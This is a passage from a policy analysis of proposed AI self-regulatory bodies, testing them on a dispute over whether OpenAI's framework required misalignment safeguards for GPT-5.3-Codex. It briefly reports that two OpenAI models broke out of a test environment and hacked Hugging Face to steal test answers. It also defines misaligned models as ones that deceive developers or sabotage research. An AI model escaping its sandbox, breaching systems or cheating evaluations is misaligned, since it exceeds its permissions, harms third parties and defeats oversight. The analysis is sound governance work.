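If all 22 members vote and the industry side is united, it needs only two public members to overcome that majority and win 12–10. Two defections would also be enough under the margins Thomas suggests, whether the independents are ahead by two or by three. Nguyen and colleagues describe a related worry about FINRA called "composition drift", in which the public members' conflicts of interest change over time and the board can move away from the public's priorities without any change in the number of seats.

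Thomas's method for choosing independent members adds to this risk. A committee with an independent majority would nominate them, but each candidate would then need majority support from both the industry members and the current independent members. On a board like FINRA's, five of the ten industry members could block anyone known for strict readings, while the independent members would have no similar veto over the members whom companies elect. The supervisor could veto a candidate but not appoint one. Thomas sensibly wants independent members whom the industry respects, since companies are more likely to accept a costly decision from someone they helped to choose. Consulting the industry without requiring its consent would keep some of that benefit with less risk.

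There is a little data on how FINRA itself behaves. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", which would warn investors away from them. Kahn reported that SLCG Economic Consulting found FINRA did not label any firm in the first year. Using public records of customer complaints, regulatory events and brokers who came from expelled firms, SLCG identified at least 13 firms that it thought should have received the label.

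This is a reason for concern, but it doesn't prove industry control. SLCG advises law firms that work on securities disputes, and it chose the 13 by its own analysis, without FINRA's confidential information. Some firms might have improved after a private warning. A regulator can also need more than a year to use a new power well. The finding also concerns enforcement, and isn't direct evidence of whether FINRA interprets its rules leniently. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has made a more specific criticism, saying its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one periodically than to comply. Fines on FINRA's scale would matter even less to an AI developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

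NERC's record is more relevant to interpretation. The companies that had to obey its standards voted on what the standards meant, and NERC chose the less demanding reading for Manitoba Hydro, PacifiCorp and Duke. Thomas would not put interpretations to an industry vote, which removes the most obvious way for companies to press for lenient readings. But he would let companies lend staff to the committees that draft the rules, and those employees would be the natural people to ask what a rule meant.

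Thomas's second protection is rivalry among developers. Each rule costs some developers more than others, so at least one of them should want the SRO to enforce it. Suppose a strict reading of "robust" would cost one company $5 million, because it already has the necessary monitoring, but would cost each of its five rivals $50 million. That company would have a good reason to argue for the strict reading, and the expertise to do it well.

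This works only when the costs differ between companies. If the strict reading would cost all six companies $50 million, none gains an advantage from it, and a lenient reading suits everyone. Companies that meet repeatedly can also learn not to report one another, since a developer that reports a rival's weak monitoring in March may face a complaint about its own in June. Such an understanding is easier to maintain in a small group. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while Thomas expects perhaps a dozen developers in the SRO. He reasonably replies that a dozen companies are also much easier for the government and the public to watch. Rivalry is therefore useful for exposing a company that breaks a shared rule, but unreliable when all the companies would prefer a weaker rule.

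The supervisor is supposed to deal with that situation. In Thomas's design, it could enforce the rules directly, punish the SRO for neglecting them and write a rule that the SRO refused to write. This would give the companies a reason to act first, because they would rather draft a rule themselves than have the government impose one. The threat is credible only if the supervisor has enough capable people to carry it out. CAISI looked fragile in July, when its director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. According to Kahn, the administration had replaced its original choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. An SRO could hire people from frontier developers, and an agency that can't do the same will find it hard to check the SRO's work.

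The critics disagree about how much these protections can achieve. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, Graham Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for SROs but opposes using them to replace public oversight. Steele worries that the system will lock in the advantages of a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the credit-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, in which the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them.

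In response to Steele's worry, Thomas argues that frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so the cost of compliance won't keep many competitors out. That is probably right about the direct costs, but the content of the rules could still exclude competitors, because a requirement that suits companies selling access to closed models could be impossible to meet for a developer that publishes its weights. Hassabis's proposed seats for open-source representatives address this more directly than anything in Thomas's design. As another protection, Joseph Hoefer, a lobbying firm's AI officer, proposed in the Washington Examiner that any compulsory system expire after five years unless Congress voted to renew it, so the SRO would have to show that it had not become a cartel.

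### An agency or an accounting-style board

The heads of the three leading American developers all want outsiders to test frontier models but disagree about who should have the final say. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block model releases from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries and companies.

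An agency would solve part of the interpretation problem, since it could interpret its own rules without a second body's approval. It would still need experts who could do this quickly and well. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an agency high salaries, industry funding and faster procedures. His argument for an SRO is that Congress has repeatedly done this for SROs but never for an agency.

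OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes building up CAISI instead of creating an SRO. Flexible hiring rules, like those the government used for its semiconductor program, would reduce the salary gap. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release and could recommend safeguards, but could not block a model. The developer would make the final decision and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

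Like Google, OpenAI wants annual outside audits of whether developers follow their own frameworks. OpenAI's audits would use common standards, so auditors would be less likely to interpret the same word differently. But its proposal has no procedure for questions the standards don't answer. Publishing the evaluations would help outsiders notice when CAISI and a developer disagree, which they couldn't do from Google's confidential audit reports. But no one, including CAISI, would have to say which was right.

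The Cato Institute article that proposed keeping coercive decisions in government also opposed a single SRO. It suggested several smaller bodies, such as one for hacking risks under the federal cybersecurity agency and one for biological risks under the health department. CAISI would set a minimum standard for all of them. Each body would know its subject better than a general regulator could. But developers usually write one framework for all their risks, so two bodies could interpret the same promise of "robust" safeguards differently. That may sometimes be correct, because the dangers differ. CAISI would need the authority to decide which differences are justified and which are accidental.

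Gadinis objects to any federal supervisor. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, nearly every agency answers to the president, so he would rather copy the way international accounting standards developed. Accountants' organizations set up a committee to write them in 1973, and for about 25 years it was essentially a club. The SEC then refused to recognize the standards unless the committee changed. In 2001 a new board, separate from the industry, replaced the committee. Its members worked full-time, gave up their positions at firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009, a group of public authorities that includes the SEC and the European Commission has had the power to veto appointments to the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

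For AI, a similar board would write the standard, and independent auditors would check whether each developer had met it. This is the most promising model for settling what disputed words mean, partly because the international accounting board has an interpretations committee, which the AI proposals have not copied. Companies and auditors can send the committee questions about an unclear accounting standard. The committee publishes its answers, and explains its reasons if it decides that the standard needs no interpretation.

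The model is less promising on enforcement. A company follows accounting standards because securities regulators and stock exchanges won't accept its accounts otherwise. AI developers have no equivalent reason yet. They would have one if the government, large customers or insurers refused to deal with developers that fail an audit. The history also supports Steele's point better than Gadinis's, since the club of accountants reformed itself only when a government agency refused to accept its work.

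### The position in December 2026

The administration has not adopted the Bessent plan, which is probably no longer its main approach. Officials circulated a draft executive order calling for an AI SRO, but it had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In mid-September Gadinis still described a Treasury proposal for a FINRA-like body, but one supervised by a Treasury official instead of the SEC. On 25 September Trump said Bessent would stay at the Treasury and not become his AI czar, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026).

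The companies signed the Joint Commitment four days later. Trump then put the director of national intelligence and the FTC chairman in charge of the AI task force (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Its members have to reconcile "fiercely divided" groups in the Cabinet, according to Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026). None of the deadlines the task force announced in December involves an SRO. They are part of what Semafor called a "nonbinding accord" (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

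The plan could still return. The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), so its report is due around the end of January 2027 and could recommend an SRO. Thomas has suggested that the president could start without Congress by using the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and protect it from antitrust claims. The group would write testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and the government could buy AI only from companies that followed them. Compulsory membership and binding rules would still need a statute.

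As of 4 December, the three main federal proposals in Congress would each put a regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but none has become law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

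A Commerce regulator could itself answer questions about what a safety commitment means, or it could supervise an SRO that did, much as Thomas proposes for CAISI. Developers and their auditors would have to wait for either. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until mid-2028.

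## One disputed AI safeguard taken through both procedures

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work through long tasks by itself. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, which means roughly that it could remove the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on the model's risks and safeguards, the company had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable but treated it as such because it couldn't rule the possibility out.

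Within a week the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of ignoring its own safety framework. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The Midas Project thought a High rating required safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that deceives its developer, sabotages research or hides what it can do. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

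### One row of a table

The disputed words are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in a table that matches each dangerous capability with a risk and a set of safeguards. The row for High cybersecurity capability, shortened, looks like this:

| Capability | Risk | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations | Attackers could automate many more attacks. "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that can get around OpenAI's technical controls could undermine its handling of every other risk. | Security controls. Protection against misuse for external deployment. Protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". Help with cyberdefense. |

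The autonomy condition is in the middle column and the duty is in the right-hand column. The dispute is about whether the condition also applies to the duty.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument that it does. The safeguards are supposed to be specific to the risk beside them, and OpenAI's method for choosing them starts with the plausible ways a harm could happen. If a model can't work alone for long enough to escape its controls and do damage, a misalignment safeguard has nothing to prevent.

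The wording of the right-hand column favors the Midas Project. OpenAI limited the misalignment duty there to "large-scale internal deployment" and could have added autonomy as a condition, but didn't. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists claims it could make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough, and one of them is that the model lacks autonomous capability. That claim would be pointless if the duty applied only to autonomous models.

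The list suggests a compromise that neither side proposed. A High rating triggers the duty, but OpenAI can meet it by showing that the model lacks the autonomy to cause the harm. This seems the best reading of the text, and it puts the burden of proof on OpenAI. OpenAI said it had no evidence of long-range autonomy, but also that it had no robust tests for it and relied on substitutes. It had assumed the worst about cybersecurity because it couldn't rule it out, but it assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy despite similar uncertainty.

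The evidence was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80 percent of OpenAI's simulated attack scenarios, compared with 53 percent for the previous Codex model, and OpenAI took its performance as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI, the government's evaluation center, found the model still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a test by the security company Irregular, and OpenAI's own experts judged that it fell short of long-range autonomy. OpenAI's safety argument was based mainly on what the model couldn't do, and Apollo Research, which tested the model for sabotage, warned that its improved abilities might weaken arguments of that kind.

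OpenAI monitored its employees' use of the model, but only after the fact. The OpenAI system card concedes that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use. If the duty applied, OpenAI would therefore have had trouble showing that it had complied.

### From February to November

In the system card, OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to make the intended meaning more explicit in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me." The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, the state attorney general could have taken up the question. The office told Nolan it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation.

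The argument returned in July, when two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. They had reportedly worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now that autonomy was no longer in doubt (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). The incident shows that the safeguard addressed a real danger, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same autonomy five months earlier.

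The incident started a second dispute about wording. OpenAI had promised to halt development of a model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought the models had probably reached it, but acknowledged that the phrase might require a more serious kind of flaw than the ones the models had exploited. OpenAI didn't answer questions about whether the models had reached Critical.

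On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stricter monitoring and said the company "will evolve" the Preparedness Framework. The clarification that OpenAI had promised in February was apparently still to come. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model Critical for the first time.

California sued OpenAI in November after investigating the Hugging Face incident. The state alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). A court could decide that case without interpreting the cybersecurity row.

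### The question under NERC's method

No AI SRO exists, so its role in this example is hypothetical. Suppose one had been operating under a federal supervisor in January 2026, its members were the six companies that later signed the Joint Commitment, and its rules required each member to follow its own published framework. The AI SRO could treat each framework as an attachment to that rule and interpret it, as NERC can interpret an attachment that a requirement refers to.

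The question would be: "Does a High cybersecurity rating require misalignment safeguards if the model hasn't shown long-range autonomy?"

OpenAI could ask the question but had little reason to, since it could announce its own answer in a system card. The Midas Project would have had a reason to ask, but might not have been allowed to under a rule like NERC's. NERC accepts requests from those whom the grid's reliability affects directly and materially, and a watchdog's interest in safe models is much like anyone else's. Hugging Face would have had a very strong claim to be directly affected, but only after the break-in. An AI SRO should probably also take questions from watchdogs and auditors, because they are the most likely to notice when a company's practice doesn't match the text of its commitments.

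The request would then have to avoid NERC's grounds for rejection. One ground is seeking approval of a particular way of complying. "Is our monitoring good enough?" would be rejected on that ground, but this request is about what a duty means. A committee that agreed with Calvin could still reject the question because the answer is plain.

A bigger obstacle is that NERC can reject a request if a planned revision could address the issue, and OpenAI had promised a revision. This ground for rejection makes sense at NERC because NERC controls the revision, but here the company under suspicion would control it. A developer could block any awkward question by announcing that a new version was coming. The AI SRO would have to drop this ground, or apply it only when the developer had committed to a revision date and would follow the stricter reading until then.

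If the request went ahead, NERC's method would call for a drafting team with relevant expertise. The OpenAI employees who wrote the table row know the most about it, followed by people doing similar work at rival companies. The team could examine whether each reading clarifies the duty or alters its scope. OpenAI's reading moves a condition from one column to the next, which frees some models from a duty, while the Midas reading leaves the condition where it is. Under a strict rule against altering scope, that change should count against OpenAI's reading. In practice, though, NERC's experts often preferred the less demanding reading, and FERC had to reject their narrow view of "essential".

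Then the companies would vote. If only the six developers had votes, a two-thirds majority would require four votes, so three developers could block either reading, and OpenAI would keep using its own in the meantime.

Adding other groups would help, but it would also give a lot of power to whoever chose the groups. Suppose that 12 business customers and 15 safety researchers vote alongside the developers. Under NERC's formula, the six developers have a weight of 0.6 and each of the larger groups has a weight of 1. One developer, nine customers and all the researchers support the Midas reading:

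(1/6 × 0.6 + 9/12 × 1 + 15/15 × 1) ÷ 2.6 = 71 percent

The reading passes even though five of the six developers oppose it. If only seven customers support it, it gets 65 percent and fails. Without the researchers as a separate group, it would fall far short of passing in either case.

### The question under the SEC's method

The SEC's method starts with the SRO's staff, who would ask whether the framework "reasonably and fairly" implies the answer they want to give. This test is easier to meet than NERC's. A reasonable person could get the Midas reading from the right-hand column, or OpenAI's from the row as a whole. The SRO could therefore argue that it could publish either reading as guidance without filing it, and the supervisor might have no say in a question on which a company and its critics disagree.

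*General Bond* suggests more caution. In that case, the court counted reasonable disagreement about "commercial honor" against NASD, which had punished a dealer for something the rule didn't clearly forbid. If the SRO fined OpenAI under the Midas reading, OpenAI could make the same objection and add that the SRO had never warned anyone.

But unlike the dealer in *General Bond*, OpenAI wrote the framework itself, chose when to publish it and could have fixed it at any time. Contract law often resolves an ambiguity against the party that drafted the text, partly because that party was in the best position to avoid it. The same principle would suit safety frameworks. Imposing a large fine on a company for a good-faith mistake about its own table would be harsh, but requiring the safeguards from then on would be much less so.

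The SRO should also be wary of what a company says it intended. OpenAI gave its explanation in the same document that described the model that needed it. If drafts or internal guidance from April 2025 stated the autonomy condition, they would be good evidence for OpenAI. Much of the record behind a NERC standard is public, but an AI developer's drafts are private, so the SRO would need the power to ask for them.

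If the SRO decided that its answer needed filing, it could use the faster route for interpretations. But that would put a contested duty into force before anyone in government had agreed to it, which is risky after *Consumers' Research*. Full approval would be slower but safer.

### Thirty days before release

Hassabis's proposal for a standards body includes a 30-day review, so suppose the question had arrived on 6 January, 30 days before OpenAI released the model.

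| Route | When an answer could arrive | Compared with the release on 5 February |
|---|---|---|
| Informal guidance from staff | Within days or weeks | Before |
| Interpretation that takes effect on filing | The day the SRO files it | Before, if staff draft it within the month |
| Full approval on the SEC's timetable | 5 February to 3 September | The same day to almost seven months later |
| NERC's comment period and final ballot | 2 March at the earliest | At least 25 days later |

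These dates understate how long the slower routes would take. The 5 February date for full approval is possible only if the SRO drafted its answer and the supervisor published it on the day the question arrived. NERC's 45-day comment period would end on 20 February, and the date in the table leaves no time to draft an answer, respond to comments or get board and supervisor approval. NERC's actual interpretations have taken years. By 3 September, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5.6 and was releasing GPT-6 Astra.

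A faster procedure would not entirely solve the problem, because the disputed duty applies to large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI's staff were using GPT-5.3-Codex before its public release. A review in the 30 days before release might confirm that the company should have installed a safeguard weeks or months earlier.

It would have been better to ask when OpenAI published the framework on 15 April 2025, 296 days before it released the model. Even the SEC's longest timetable, 240 days from publication, would have fit into that period. OpenAI wrote in February that it had only "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. An SRO that read each new framework closely and sent the developer questions would have had a good chance of noticing the ambiguity sooner, because lawyers look for things like a duty with a condition in the neighboring column.

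An SRO that reads commitments early would still need a quick way to answer questions that arise only once a model exists. For example, few people would have thought to ask which flaws count as "all severity levels" until a model had broken into a real company.

### When the company writes its own rule

Dealers couldn't rewrite the fair-price rule after NASD published the 5 percent policy, and Duke Energy couldn't delete "essential" after FERC rejected NERC's reading of it. But if an AI SRO adopted the Midas reading, OpenAI could remove the misalignment duty the next day. Johnston described SB 53 to Nolan as a law that lets a company choose its plan and change it as needed, provided that it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* complains that developers write the standards for their own work as well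 as grade it.

An answer from the SRO would still have some value, because OpenAI would have to weaken its promise in public, where customers, employees and legislators could see it, instead of reaching the same result through a note explaining what it had meant. But the answer would affect only how visible the retreat was.

OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its safeguards without an amendment. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own, as long as it acknowledges the change publicly, judges that overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase and remains more protective than the other developer. OpenAI's obligations can therefore depend on what Meta or xAI does. An SRO with access to all six companies could check whether a rival's safeguards were weaker, which OpenAI would find hard to do from outside.

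A developer can also have more than one framework. In May, OpenAI published the document that SB 53 requires, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers loss of control over a model as a separate risk. In it, the company promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or Astra by mid-September. The Midas Project counted at least three violations of the law. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements.

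This makes it harder to tell which document governs the February question. The sentence about misalignment is in the framework that OpenAI calls its foundation, but the legal duty may now attach mainly to the other framework. Before interpreting either, an SRO would have to make each developer state which documents contain its commitments and which one prevails if they conflict.

NERC's voters also differ from the companies that would vote on OpenAI's text, because a utility must comply with the reading it votes for. That gives it a reason to take the cost of a strict reading seriously, but also tempts it to be lenient. Google could vote for a strict reading of OpenAI's framework at no expense to itself. It might do so to slow a competitor, or it might vote for a lenient reading in the hope that OpenAI will return the favor. Either vote would be weak evidence of what the table means.

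Some of the evidence would have to stay secret as well. OpenAI published only a summary of its report on cybersecurity safeguards because the full version contained details that could help attackers. Voters might need those details to decide whether a particular model has long-range autonomy, but they don't need them to decide whether a condition in one column governs a duty in the next. If the SRO decided these questions separately, a company couldn't use secrecy about its tests to avoid a public answer about what it promised.

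### Testing four remedies

A shared glossary like the one NERC keeps for its standards is the most obvious remedy, but it wouldn't have settled the February dispute, which was about the scope of a condition. OpenAI's framework already defined long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. A glossary would have helped more with the next question, whether GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability, but only if the definition came with a test that the companies accepted. A glossary could also explain "all severity levels".

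Two of NERC's rules for its glossary are worth copying. A definition can't contain a duty, which keeps people from slipping new requirements into it. NERC must also consider every standard that uses a term before changing it. With six frameworks sharing one glossary, a small change to "deployment" could alter six companies' promises. However, NERC doesn't define words that a standard uses in their dictionary sense, so "large-scale" might never get a definition. Someone would still have to decide whether 500 employees are enough to qualify.

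The amendment problem needs a different remedy. A NERC interpretation stands until a revision of the standard incorporates or replaces it. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to either add the safeguards or publicly withdraw the promise. But it could still have amended the framework on the morning of the release, so the rule would also have to limit each amendment to models whose large-scale use begins after the company publishes it.

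This remedy penalizes precision. Outsiders could identify a possible violation by OpenAI because the company had written down a specific duty with a specific trigger. It is much harder to show that a company that promises only "appropriate measures" has broken its word. If binding answers penalized developers for writing clearly, their next frameworks would be vaguer. To prevent this, the SRO would need to set minimum requirements for what a framework covers, which would mean writing part of the text itself.

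Provisional answers could address the lack of time. The SRO's staff might reply within ten working days, and the supervisor might review the reply within 60. The answer would bind nobody until the supervisor approved it, so no duty would take effect without the government's agreement. Developers would still have a reason to comply, because the SRO wouldn't penalize a developer that had followed the provisional answer.

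The staff would have to decide how cautious to be when they were unsure. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the compromise reading would have been a good provisional answer. Under it, OpenAI would have written down its case that the model lacks long-range autonomy and let an outsider check it before using the model widely. If the supervisor later preferred OpenAI's reading, the company would have wasted a few weeks of work. But if the staff had started with OpenAI's reading and the supervisor rejected it, employees would have been using the model without adequate safeguards until then.

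Leaning toward caution would be harder to justify for the Critical threshold, where the stricter reading means halting development. In August OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. A company that did this because of a provisional answer that later proved wrong could not recover the lost time. The supervisor should therefore decide for itself, within days, whether development must halt.

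Recusal, the last remedy, makes it harder for a company to win approval for its own reading but no easier for anyone to adopt a stricter one. It also leaves the decision to the company's competitors. If all six developers vote and OpenAI favors its own reading, that reading needs three of the other five votes to reach two-thirds. If OpenAI steps aside, its reading needs four of the five. The Midas reading needs four of those five whether OpenAI votes against it or doesn't vote.

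Giving no company a vote would be simpler. OpenAI could explain what it meant and hand over its drafts, rivals could comment on how they use similar words, and a small panel of people who work for none of them could decide. The panel would still draw on industry expertise, but its answer wouldn't depend on the companies' tactical interests.

### The same SRO and "independent external auditor"

Suppose the SRO has to interpret the Joint Commitment, under which each of the six companies is to hire an independent external auditor by 31 December 2026. One company wants to pay a firm $2 million for the audit. The same firm earns $20 million a year advising the company and helped design the controls it would audit. The SRO has to decide whether the firm is independent.

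NERC's method would handle this fairly well once someone had removed the firm's name and changed the question from "May we hire this firm?", which is a request to approve one way of complying, to "Can an auditor be independent if it designed the controls?", which is about what a word means. The answer is surely no, because such an auditor would be assessing its own work, and few people could call that answer a new duty. The consulting fees are more difficult. The SRO could reasonably say that a large enough income from other work compromises independence, but it would be making a rule if it capped that income at half the audit fee, since nobody could find that figure in the word "independent". Under the SEC's method, the SRO would have to file the figure and probably seek full approval.

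Several difficulties in the OpenAI case would largely not arise here. All six companies made the same promise, so one interpretation would apply to them all, and none could avoid it by rewording its own commitment. A company that voted for a strict reading would have to follow it too. Secrecy would matter less, because the SRO could judge a firm's fees and contracts without learning anything about how to attack a model. Mistakes would be easier to correct, since a company can replace its auditor the following year.

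The shared text creates a different danger, which is that all six companies might prefer a lenient definition of "independent" because it would let each hire a familiar firm at a lower price. Four votes would be enough to adopt it. The supervisor would therefore have to look hardest at the answers the companies agreed on.

The White House announced the deadline on 3 December, only 28 days before it falls, so NERC's comment period would be too long here as well. A strict reading of "independent" might also leave few firms to choose from. An Institute for Security and Technology commentary on OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that a certified group of assessors doesn't exist yet. The SRO would be under pressure to decide that a firm with large consulting fees is "independent", at least for now. It would do better to rule that the firm isn't independent and grant a one-year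 exemption on condition that the company publishes the fees. The companies could then meet their deadline, and the strict definition would still apply when the exemption ran out.
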